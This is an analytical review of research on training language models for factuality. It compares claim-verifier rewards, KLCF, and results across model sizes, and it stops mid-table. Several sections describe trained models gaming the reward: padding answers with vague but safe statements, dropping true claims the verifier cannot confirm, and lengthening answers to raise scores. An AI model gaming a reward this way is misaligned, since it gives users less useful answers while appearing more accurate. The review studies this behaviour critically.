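Training a model on new facts can also damage its knowledge of old ones, even when the new facts are true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted short questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could answer them, and counted a fact as unknown if none of 170 attempts was right. They fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

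The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes, the model had picked up few of them and they did little harm. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula described the results quite well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, and accuracy is in percent. For each tenth of the training set that consists of newly learned facts, test accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The pattern also held for kinds of fact that weren't in the training set, although the drop was smaller.

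The most extreme version used only unknown facts. Between the early stopping point and the end of training, accuracy on facts the model had originally known well fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. By then the model could answer every training question, but it correctly answered only 3.2% of questions about unknown facts it hadn't trained on. This fits the hospital example, in which acquired facts help only with the questions used to teach them.

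Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" seemed to prevent the damage. When the model didn't know half of the training facts, its accuracy with the original answers fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. With the "I don't know" labels, it answered a little over half of the questions and got 61.8% of those right at both points.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, with supervised training on short questions. Reinforcement learning should expose the model to fewer unfamiliar facts because it trains on the model's own answers. But when a lucky guess earns a reward, the model is still trained on an unfamiliar fact, which could both teach it the fact and encourage it to guess. Atmakuru and Goyal found a decline in "None of the above" choices, which also suggests that training can encourage guessing, although the statements in their study were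 false.

The 2024 experiments did not establish why learning new facts makes models less accurate on facts they already knew. Schulman's explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this by teaching models invented facts about which country a place is in, using realistic place names such as "Bergadena" for some and random codes for others. If a habit of answering were the main cause, both kinds should lower accuracy on existing facts by similar amounts. With a million new facts, realistic names lowered it by 39 points, while codes lowered it by no more than 4.

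The damage therefore seems to come mainly from interference between similar things. A model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece may start to place Milan there too. With 10,000 facts, the drop shrank as more random characters were mixed into the names, from 10.3 points for fully realistic names to 2.1 for pure codes. Claim-verifier training mostly deals with real people and places, so any new content it stores would be the more damaging kind.

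Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit the loss of old facts. Training only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, protected old facts but stopped the model from learning new ones. The other method, self-distillation, penalises the model for departing from the output of an earlier copy of itself. In their main experiment, it cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning works similarly, so if the result carries over, a strong enough penalty might protect a model's existing knowledge. It wouldn't necessarily stop the model from learning falsehoods that the new training rewards.

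## Whether long answers gain true claims or only lose false ones

The most direct evidence for long answers is the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer before and after training with a claim verifier. Chen and colleagues report both counts. Suppressing false claims would not explain a rise in supported ones.

### The full reward and the overall result

For an answer with F supported claims out of T, Chen and colleagues define the reward as

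$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,w$$

Here w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the untrained Llama model, and 0 otherwise. The judge is that same untrained model, instructed not to check facts or favour the longer answer. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward has no explicit bonus for detail.

The researchers tested the trained model on six sets of prompts and scored its answers with the original VeriScore, not the faster version they had built for training. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. When GPT-4o compared answers for general quality, it picked the trained model's answer 54.4% of the time.

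### Splitting the gain into removals and additions

These counts make it possible to work out what precision would have been if only one of them had changed.

| | Supported | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 51.5% |
| Only the removals | 23.5 | 10.8 | 68.5% |
| Only the additions | 29.0 | 22.1 | 56.8% |
| Both | 29.0 | 10.8 | 72.9% |

Removing unsupported claims alone would have raised precision by 17.0 points, and adding supported ones alone would have raised it by 5.2. Together they raised it by 21.3 points, slightly less than the sum, because each change has less effect once the other has happened. Removals account for between three quarters and four fifths of the gain, depending on which change is counted first.

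The precisions in the table are higher than the reported 45.0% and 68.1% because they are ratios of averages, in which longer answers count for more. Suppose one answer has 30 supported claims out of 40 and another has 2 out of 10. Their precisions are 75% and 20%, with a mean of 47.5%, but together they have 32 supported claims out of 50, or 64%. The untrained model wrote more claims on the benchmarks where it was more accurate, which raises the ratio in the same way.

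The split describes net changes. A false claim may have disappeared because the model left it out or because it corrected it. The total number of claims fell by only 5.8, so the counts fit either a model that corrected 5.5 false claims and dropped another 5.8, or one that dropped all 11.3 and added 5.5 true claims about something else.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The untrained model's supported counts on the six benchmarks average 24.1, but the reported average is 23.5. If the individual counts are right, supported claims rose by about 20%, not the reported 23%.

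### Where the extra true claims appeared

The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
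| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |

On LongFact and FAVA, precision rose by about 20 points with almost no change in the number of true claims, as one would expect from suppressing false claims. Biographies gained 4.5 true claims, an increase of 44%. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-checked prompts, true claims more than doubled, accounting for about two fifths of the total increase.

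The gain on Factory-Hard probably doesn't consist mainly of specific facts about the questions. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, made only 10.9 supported claims per answer, with a precision of 22.3%. The trained 8B model made nearly twice as many, with more than double the precision. It surely doesn't store more facts about obscure subjects than a model over 80 times its size, so it probably wrote about safer things. Factory-Hard is also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not.

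The biography results are more convincing. The trained model made 14.8 supported claims, still well below DeepSeek-V3's 24.0, and GPT-4o preferred its answers by a clear margin. Biographies also leave less room for general background, though they don't exclude it.

### What each stage of training did

Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of about 3,000 prompts. This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Online reinforcement learning then raised precision to 68.1% and supported claims to 29.0.

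The paper doesn't report the number of unsupported claims after the fine-tuning stage, but precision and the supported count give a rough estimate for each benchmark. For the untrained and final models, this method overstates the published unsupported counts by a little under a fifth. Correcting for that puts the fine-tuned model at about 11 unsupported claims per answer, almost the same as the final model's 10.8.

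If this estimate is right, the supervised stage did nearly all of the removing and the online stage did all of the adding. Keeping the most precise of ten answers favours those that leave out doubtful claims. The two handwritten examples that the researchers used to elicit reasoning also leave out doubtful claims. In one, the reasoning gives a possible start time for the 1886 Haymarket rally in Chicago but marks it as uncertain, and the answer omits it.

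The online stage added 11.5 supported claims, but about six of these only made up for what fine-tuning had removed. Answers grew sharply early in online training and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first learned to give more detail and then refined its accuracy and relevance.

They also ran offline DPO from the same fine-tuned model. It reached almost the same precision as the online method, 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The online method's advantage is therefore mostly in relevance and detail. Its reward included a judge of answer quality, which wasn't used for the DPO pairs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of that advantage comes from training online.

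*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran the online recipe with about a tenth of the training steps, adjusting a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on AlpacaFact. Too little reinforcement learning could explain why they didn't recover, but not why the supervised stage also differed from the original. Supervised fine-tuning on the data that Chen and colleagues released lowered the supported counts, as in the original, but left precision almost unchanged instead of raising it by about ten points on each benchmark. Training only the add-on may explain this difference. Even after the reinforcement learning, only 83% of the rerun's biographies and 60% of its AlpacaFact answers followed the required reasoning format.

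### Two answers about one hospital

In the published answers about Bellevue Hospital, the untrained model gave a long list of notable people, events and statistics. It described an 1839 riot that killed 13 patients and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital. The trained model's answer named no doctors, did not mention the riot, and gave no figures for budget, staff or beds. The reader is better off without many of the removed details.

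Besides the street address, the trained answer adds that the hospital began as an almshouse, a specific fact that the untrained model left out.

The trained model's answer also loses at least one true and useful fact. The untrained model's answer correctly included that Bellevue is a Level I trauma center. The trained model's reasoning includes that the hospital is a major trauma center, but its answer does not, so the model left out a fact it had access to.

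Other claims became vaguer. The untrained model called the emergency department one of the busiest in the country, while the trained model called it one of the busiest in New York City. The trained model also said that Bellevue, like many healthcare facilities, played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is true of almost any large hospital. A verifier can find support for that claim as well as for the one about the almshouse, and each adds one to F.

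### Padding with safe truths

The reward encourages such general statements. For an answer with 28 supported claims out of 40, F/(T + 1) is 0.683. Dropping two false claims raises this to 0.718, and adding five statements certain to be supported raises it to 0.717. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that the term also rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same, so the reward favours longer answers even when λ is zero.

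The comparison with the untrained model's answer counteracts this. Winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, and the model in this example would have to add about 19 safe statements to gain as much. Chen and colleagues trained separate models with different weights on the parts of the reward, and the results show how much the comparison matters.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported | Unsupported | Preferred (%) |
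|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

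When the reward included a small bonus for detail but no relevance term, the trained model had the highest precision in the table and made nearly 15 more supported claims than the untrained model. However, GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both the precision and the number of supported claims.

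The number of supported claims also ranges from 29.0 to 44.2 across models that started from the same weights and trained on the same questions, and their knowledge is unlikely to vary that much. F depends heavily on how much the reward encourages a model to say, so an increase of 5.5 is by itself weak evidence of better recall.

Some of the increase probably comes from relevant claims, though. Adding the relevance term to the precision-only reward raised the preference rate by 10.9 points and reduced the number of supported claims by only one per answer. If the whole increase had been irrelevant statements, a reward that discouraged them should have removed more. But the judge compares whole answers and doesn't count irrelevant claims, so an answer can win even if it contains several.

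The rerun used a language model to label each supported claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. Before training, about 12% of the supported claims in biographies and 20% of those in AlpacaFact answers were irrelevant. After training, the shares were about 11% and 25%. This short run therefore added no padding to biographies and perhaps a little to AlpacaFact answers. The labels exaggerate the problem, since people agreed with only 55% of the model's decisions to discard a claim as irrelevant.

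Nobody seems to have published such a count for the fully trained model. If a fifth of the untrained model's 23.5 supported claims were irrelevant, 18.8 were relevant. Padding would explain the entire gain only if 35% of the trained model's 29.0 supported claims were irrelevant. That share is well above any in the rerun, but plausible for Factory-Hard.

### Reasoning before the answer

The untrained Llama model answers straight away, while the trained model writes out its reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* found that reasoning can help a model recall more stored facts without any change to its weights. Some of the extra true claims may therefore come from reasoning before answering rather than from what the verifier rewarded.

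Reasoning doesn't reliably add supported claims to long answers. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. QwQ-32B made 27.3 supported claims per answer, compared with 21.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, but its precision was 13 points lower. DeepSeek-R1 made 27.0, compared with 30.7 for DeepSeek-V3, and its precision was 10 points lower. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models were trained on mathematics and code without enough attention to factual accuracy.

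The fine-tuned Llama model already reasoned before answering and made only 17.5 supported claims, so switching reasoning on can't by itself explain the later rise to 29.0. Online training may have taught the model to reason more productively. The results lack a comparison with the untrained model given the same two reasoning examples in its prompt. The researchers sampled such answers to build their training data but don't report their average score.

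*Only Say What You Know* provides indirect evidence from its claim-verifier runs. Recall rose by 10.2 and 12.9 points for the two Llama models, which first had to learn to reason. It changed by only −1.6, −1.4 and +1.2 points for the three Qwen3 models, which already reasoned. Learning to reason therefore probably contributed much of the Llama gain, although these runs may have had too little training to be conclusive.

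In that study, Llama-3.1-8B's recall on Factory-Hard rose by 24.6 points while its precision fell by 8.8. So the model wrote many more true claims, but a smaller share of its claims were true. Evidently, longer answers alone can raise F on this benchmark.

### Claims that the verifier gets wrong

The verifier's errors could account for even more of the apparent gain. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted were supported, but so were 35% of those it had rejected.

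Applying these rates to the counts from Chen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many claims were really supported before and after training:

$$0.97\times23.5+0.35\times22.1\approx30.5$$

$$0.97\times29.0+0.35\times10.8\approx31.9$$

The gain in true claims shrinks from 5.5 to 1.4. False claims still fall substantially, from about 15.1 to 7.9. On this estimate, most of the rise in F comes from the model replacing true claims that the verifier fails to confirm with true claims that it can confirm easily, which the reward encourages.

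The estimate depends on error rates from a small sample of other models' answers, and VeriScore may have been set up differently for them. The trained model may also make fewer obscure claims. If so, a larger share of its rejected claims would be false, and its true total would be even lower. The gain would be 3.1 claims if only 20% of rejected claims were really supported, and zero if about 47% were.

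When the rerun checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. Chen and colleagues used different language models for the verifier in training and testing, which makes it less likely that their model merely learned one verifier's quirks. But both verifiers extract claims and search Google in much the same way, and no human checked the answers in the study.

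### Rewarding recall of the model's own facts

Rewarding a model for stating specific facts, chosen in advance, gives it less incentive to pad its answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called KLCF, which draws the facts from the model's own earlier answers. If a model states more true claims after such training, without receiving outside facts, better access to what it already stored is enough to explain the improvement.

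Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu first had the untrained model answer about 13,000 questions. A smaller model split the answers into claims, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each one against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The researchers kept the supported claims and removed duplicates and trivia. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this left a checklist of about 11 facts per question.

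During reinforcement learning, another model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every fact as consistent, contradictory or missing. With c, k and m as the numbers of each, the two checklist rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{c}{c+k+m}\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{c}{c+k}$$

Leaving out a listed fact lowers recall, and getting it wrong lowers both checklist rewards. These rewards don't cover claims outside the checklist, so a separate truthfulness model estimates the probability that each claim in the answer is true and averages these probabilities. The main version gives this average half the weight and splits the rest equally between the checklist rewards. It also includes a small reward for general quality and a penalty for very long answers.

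The truthfulness model does not retrieve evidence during reinforcement learning. It is a copy of the untrained model, fine-tuned on claims from the first stage that the Wikipedia check had marked as supported or refuted. KLCF therefore closely resembles claim-verifier training, except that the outside evidence is introduced before reinforcement learning starts.

The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the pretrained model. Recall is the number of supported claims in an answer divided by 32 on LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and by 64 on the other two datasets, capped at 100% per answer. It does not measure how much of a checklist the answer covers.

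| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | Factory-Hard recall | Factory-Hard precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ten examples in the prompt) | 66.1 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 68.5 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 24.3 | 26.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 24.3 | 49.2 |
| Both, main version | 68.1 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 29.6 | 35.0 |

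On LongFact, KLCF raised recall from 61.4% to 77.6%, or from about 39 supported claims to about 50, counting at most 64 per answer. Precision rose by only two points, so the number of unsupported claims can't have fallen much and may have risen. Chen and colleagues found almost the reverse on the same benchmark, where nearly all the improvement came from removing false claims. On LongWiki, however, KLCF raised precision by 12 points and recall by only two.

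The truthfulness reward alone strongly suppressed claims on LongWiki, where recall fell by 29 points and precision rose by 29. The checklist alone raised recall on LongFact by 11.5 points and slightly lowered precision. Whether a model becomes more cautious or more forthcoming seems to depend largely on what it is rewarded for.

The checklist-only run also helps answer the main objection to KLCF as evidence for access. The paper describes the reward as free of external knowledge, but the truthfulness model was trained on labels checked against Wikipedia and might pass on some of that information. Without that model, LongFact recall still rose by about 70% as much as it did with the full reward. The checklist alone added less than two points on LongWiki and Factory-Hard, so this argument depends on LongFact alone.

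The labels may not have taught the truthfulness model much. On a balanced test of 3,000 claims, it was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the untrained model with a few examples in its prompt, so most of its ability to tell true claims from false ones was there before training. It could still have memorised verdicts on particular claims from the training questions, but that should help little on test questions about other subjects.

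Wikipedia was also used to filter the model's claims for the checklists. The model could learn from this filtering which of its conflicting statements was right, but the filter couldn't add a fact that the model had never produced. Some listed facts may have been lucky guesses, but learning those would mainly help on the training questions.

The additional claims may reflect better recall or just longer answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers started from a model that already reasoned and rewarded it for factual precision plus the number of claims, with no checklist. This achieved most of what the checklist did. LongFact recall rose from 40.3% to 65.2%, compared with 66.8% for KLCF from the same starting point. Precision was 75.7%, compared with 78.3% for KLCF.

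KLCF training raised LongFact recall from 41.2% to 68.6% and precision from 78.8% to 80.8% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answered directly both before and after training. A model can evidently be trained to state many more true claims without learning to reason first.

The best evidence against padding comes from the training questions. During training, the share of checklist facts that the model's answers included rose from about 40% to 75%, and adding general background can't raise that score. Part of the increase must come from length, since responses grew from around 100 tokens to 700, and training rewarded the model for stating these facts. A stronger test would build checklists in the same way for new questions, from the untrained model's answers, and compare how many of those facts the trained and untrained models state at the same length.

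## How gains differ between small and large models

Most of the models described so far have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models most people use. Results at several sizes give some idea of whether the gains carry over to larger models. They also help test the three explanations, because we would expect a different pattern under each.

### What each explanation predicts

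If training mainly suppresses doubtful claims, false claims should fall most in the models with the least knowledge, because they make the most false claims. The number of correct answers should stay level or fall slightly at every size. But a model can leave out a false claim only if it has some internal signal that the claim is doubtful, and small models may also have less reliable signals.

If training improves access, correct answers should increase most where the gap between the facts a model stores and those it produces by default is widest. Larger models produce more facts by default but also store more, so the gap may not be widest in the smallest models. As a rough test, Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models PopQA questions, once asking for a direct answer and once telling them to recall related facts before answering. The second prompt raised accuracy by 5.7 points for the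 8B model, 7.1 for the 30B model and 11.2 for the 235B model. On medical codes, it added 6.8, 9.1 and 8.9 points. A prompt can't add facts to the weights, so the gap doesn't seem to shrink as models grow. Larger models may also just be better at following the longer prompt.

If training adds new facts, the gains should depend on the amount of feedback, particularly the number of correct guesses the verifier confirms. Two models that receive the same number of verdicts should learn roughly the same number of facts, though the larger one should learn somewhat more because it guesses better.

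### Short answers from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues made the widest comparison. Their short-answer experiments, which used no claim verifier, included Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on Natural Questions. Each model answered 10,000 questions five times in each of eight passes, and so received 400,000 verdicts.

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure the gain. If accuracy rises from a to b percent, they are

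$$b-a,\qquad \frac{b-a}{a},\qquad \frac{b-a}{100-a}$$

These are the gain in points, the gain relative to the starting score, and the share of the original errors that training removed.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Relative to start | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42 | 34.12 | 12.7 | 59% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.24 | 41.88 | 16.6 | 66% | 22.3% |
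| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.94 | 42.06 | 14.1 | 51% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.64 | 49.61 | 15.0 | 43% | 22.9% |

The ranking of the model sizes differs across the three measures. From largest gain to smallest, the order is 14B, 72B, 32B, 7B in points; 14B, 7B, 32B, 72B relative to the starting score; and 72B, 14B, 32B, 7B by the share of errors removed. The 72B model ranks last on the second measure and first on the third mostly because of arithmetic. If every model gained 15 points, the models that started higher would still have smaller relative gains and larger shares of errors removed.

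The best measure of access would divide the gain by s − a, where s is the percentage of answers the model stores and a is the percentage it states. None of the measures above does this. Nobody has measured s for this series, so the values here are invented. If the 7B model stored 50% of the answers and the 72B model 65%, training would have closed 44% of the gap for the 7B model and 49% for the 72B model.

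Still, the gain in points does not seem to disappear as models grow. The 72B model led the 7B model by 13.2 points before training and by 15.5 points afterwards. If training only fixed a weakness of small models, the 7B model should have caught up somewhat. The smaller differences in the table deserve less attention because, with about 3,300 test questions, a difference of two or three points between two gains could be due to chance, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

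Yang and colleagues removed test questions about facts that appeared in training, so the models can't have learned the tested answers from confirmed guesses. The similar gains therefore don't support acquisition, even though all four models received the same amount of feedback. Gains would also be similar if the models had similar gaps between the facts they store and the facts they state.

They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Its score rose 12.2 points, from 31.4% to 43.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with rare training facts, this model gained less than Qwen3-8B (7.05 points compared with 10.1). However, each model was tested only on questions it had previously failed, so the larger model probably faced harder ones. The difference could also easily be due to chance, since the published percentages are consistent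 with 11 correct answers out of 156 for the larger model and 21 out of 208 for the smaller.

### Why the trained 7B model nearly equals the untrained 72B model

After training, the 7B model answered 34.1% of the Natural Questions test correctly, almost the same as the 72B model's 34.6% without training. This does not mean that training is equivalent to a tenfold increase in size.

The 7B model had been trained on 10,000 questions from the same collection, with a judge marking every answer, while the 72B model received only a short instruction. With the same training, the 72B model reached 49.6%. The near tie between the trained 7B model and the instructed 72B model shows how far both models' default answers can fall short of what they can recall.

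The grading probably also favors the trained model. In Yang and colleagues' check against human graders, the judge wrongly rejected 11 of 100 answers from untrained models but 5 of 100 from trained ones. If those rates applied here, the true scores would be about 46% for the untrained 72B model and 39% for the trained 7B model, reopening a gap of six or seven points. But the check was small, and the 72B model's answers may be easier or harder to grade than those in the sample.

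The near tie also holds only for the kind of question the 7B model was trained on. Better access can't supply facts that a small model never stored, and the 7B model still scored about 4% on the much harder SimpleQA after training.

### A reward based on word counts

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained six models from three families with CorVer, a method that resembles claim-verifier training but replaces the verifier's judgment with a count. A small model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, and an index counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence's reward is −0.2 if the count is 0, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, 0 if it is 5 to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. This reward applies only to the tokens of that sentence. The whole response also gets a reward for a correct final answer and for the right format.

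The count is a crude signal. The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 81% were correct when the count was at least 20, compared with 24% when it was zero. In one of their examples, a model describing the Philadelphia Flyers' 1975 win in ice hockey's Stanley Cup invented a governor of Pennsylvania, and that sentence lost 0.2. But a sentence that gave the wrong date for the deciding game earned the full +0.1, because the names in it often appear together.

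The models reasoned briefly before answering short questions from five datasets. The table shows their average accuracy and the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6 | 33.2 | 4.60 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.4 | 37.7 | 5.31 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2 | 42.4 | 11.27 | 0.001 |
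| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.3 | 37.7 | 7.40 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7 | 45.5 | 4.78 | 0.003 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 34.5 | 45.7 | 11.26 | 0.001 |

In the Qwen3 family, larger models gain more. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge can make better use of an imperfect reward because it has more correct facts to select and connect. In the Llama family, however, the 3B model gained more than the 8B model. All three measures give the same order within each of these families, unlike in the Qwen2.5 series, where the order depends on the measure.

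The penalty offers a simpler explanation for the reversal. The two models with the smallest gains also trained under a stronger penalty. Llama-3.1-8B, the larger Llama model, had three times the penalty of the smaller one, and Qwen3-4B, the smallest Qwen3 model, had ten times the penalty of the others in its family. The penalty can't explain why Qwen3-14B gained twice as much as Qwen3-8B, since both trained under the same one.

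Qwen3-14B's low starting score may explain part of that difference. Before training, it did worse than the 8B model on three of the five datasets, including PopQA (18.9% compared with 21.5%). It is unlikely to store fewer facts than the 8B model, so it more probably declined more questions or failed more often to finish an answer within the 1,000-token limit. Refusals and empty answers scored zero, and the training penalized both, so some of the 11-point gain could come from answering more often. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar change on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Before training, another model judged 44 of its answers truthful, but only 34 both truthful and informative. After training, the figures were 55 and 54, so the number of truthful but uninformative answers fell from 10 to 1.

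Fan and colleagues trained separate models for questions that require combining several facts, and the gains for the Qwen3 models didn't increase steadily with size. On HotpotQA, they were 6.9 points at 4B, 2.4 at 8B and 6.2 at 14B. The 8B model had the highest score before training.

The amount of feedback doesn't explain why gains differ by model size. Qwen3-4B gained the least, even though it produced 6,400 graded responses during training and the other models produced 4,800. Training used three questions at each of 100 steps, or at most 300 different questions, while the five tests contain nearly 41,000. Facts learned from 300 questions couldn't raise accuracy by 11 points on a test of that size.

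The gains on PopQA are better evidence that training improves access to stored knowledge. Fan and colleagues split the questions into four equal groups by subject popularity. For the two largest models, accuracy rose by an average of 19.8 points on the most popular subjects and 10.5 on the least popular. For the two 8B models, the gains were 8.0 and 4.5 points. The extra gain from size was therefore largest for well-known subjects, whose facts a larger model is most likely to have stored. The gain on obscure subjects is harder to explain this way, though lucky guesses may account for some of it.

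Comparing scores across studies is risky even for the same model. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.9% on Natural Questions in Fan and colleagues' study and 30.2% in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Fan and colleagues let the model reason first and scored its answers by looking for matching text, while Yang and colleagues asked for a direct answer and used a judge. That difference in procedure changed the score by 14.7 points, more than the 13.2-point gap between the untrained 7B and 72B models.

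### Long answers up to 32 billion parameters

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* compares three sizes of Qwen2.5 on long answers. Its method, KLCF, combines a checklist of the model's own facts with a truthfulness model. The table gives recall and precision in percent, measured as before.

| Test | Measure | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Recall | 52.2 → 72.4 | 61.4 → 77.6 | 53.1 → 78.4 |
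| LongFact | Precision | 60.0 → 67.5 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 69.1 → 74.7 |
| LongWiki | Recall | 52.9 → 63.3 | 66.1 → 68.1 | 66.4 → 81.2 |
| LongWiki | Precision | 35.9 → 48.7 | 43.5 → 55.2 | 45.3 → 53.2 |
| Factory-Hard | Recall | 20.3 → 25.8 | 23.9 → 29.6 | 23.4 → 30.7 |
| Factory-Hard | Precision | 26.7 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 35.0 | 31.8 → 43.4 |

The 32B model gained the most recall on all three tests. On LongFact, its answers went from about 34 supported claims to about 50, an increase of 16, compared with 13 for the 7B model and 10 for the 14B model. The 14B model gained the least on LongFact and LongWiki, so the gain in recall doesn't rise steadily with size.

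The gains in precision follow a different order. On LongWiki, precision rose most for the 7B model and least for the 32B model, but on Factory-Hard the order was reversed. The number of unsupported claims per answer on LongWiki, estimated from recall and precision, fell by about 9 at 7B, 10 at 14B and 3 at 32B. So the largest model's answers improved mainly by gaining true claims, while the smaller models' answers improved mainly by losing false ones. This fits the idea that models that know less have more false claims to suppress. But on LongFact, unsupported claims didn't fall at any size, and the estimates are rough because they combine averages and recall is capped.

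The checklists give a rough idea of how much each model could state over several attempts. Across eight sampled answers to each training question, the three models produced about 35, 38 and 37 supported claims. By this count, the 32B model could state no more than the 14B model. But in a single LongFact answer before training, it stated fewer supported claims, about 34 compared with 39. If it also stated fewer in single answers to the training questions, it had the wider gap between what it could state and what it did state. Its larger gain would then be what we would expect if training improved access to existing knowledge. After training, the two models were almost level on LongFact.

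Each model trained on about 13,000 questions, so the feedback again varied too little to explain the pattern. As in the smaller experiments, some of the added claims may be general background, and a larger model can probably supply more of it too.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with the all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR, and separately with a claim-verifier reward based on the share of supported claims. The table's last column shows how often the models were right when the prompt didn't allow them to abstain.

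| Reward | Model | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong on PopQA (%) | Right on PopQA, no abstaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | 4B | 66.2 → 37.7 | 82.2 → 46.6 | 16.4 → 16.4 |
| Binary RAR | 8B | 61.9 → 37.5 | 71.2 → 26.8 | 20.2 → 20.6 |
| Claim verifier | 4B | 66.2 → 46.9 | 82.2 → 73.0 | 16.4 → 15.4 |
| Claim verifier | 8B | 61.9 → 40.6 | 71.2 → 43.6 | 20.2 → 19.6 |

With Binary RAR, the share of false claims in long answers fell slightly more for the 4B model than for the 8B model, as expected if training works by suppression. But on PopQA, wrong answers fell by 36 points for the 4B model and 44 for the 8B model, even though the 4B model started with more of them. The gap was much larger with the claim-verifier reward, with drops of 9 points at 4B and 28 at 8B. The smaller model may be less able to tell which of its answers are doubtful. With Binary RAR, it also trained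 under a penalty three times as strong as the 8B model's, which could have limited its improvement.

The last column gives the most direct test of recall after claim-verifier training at two model sizes. Neither model recalled more on PopQA. The claim-verifier reward also lowered accuracy measured without abstention on the science questions in GPQA, from 44.2% to 40.8% at 4B and from 48.2% to 47.7% at 8B. The fall in wrong answers at these sizes therefore came from abstention rather than better recall.

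Wei and colleagues tested their TruthRL reward on a wider range of model sizes, using CRAG, a set of factual questions designed for use with retrieval. The models could consult retrieved documents in this comparison, so the results partly reflect how well the models use those documents, not just what they store.

| Model | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
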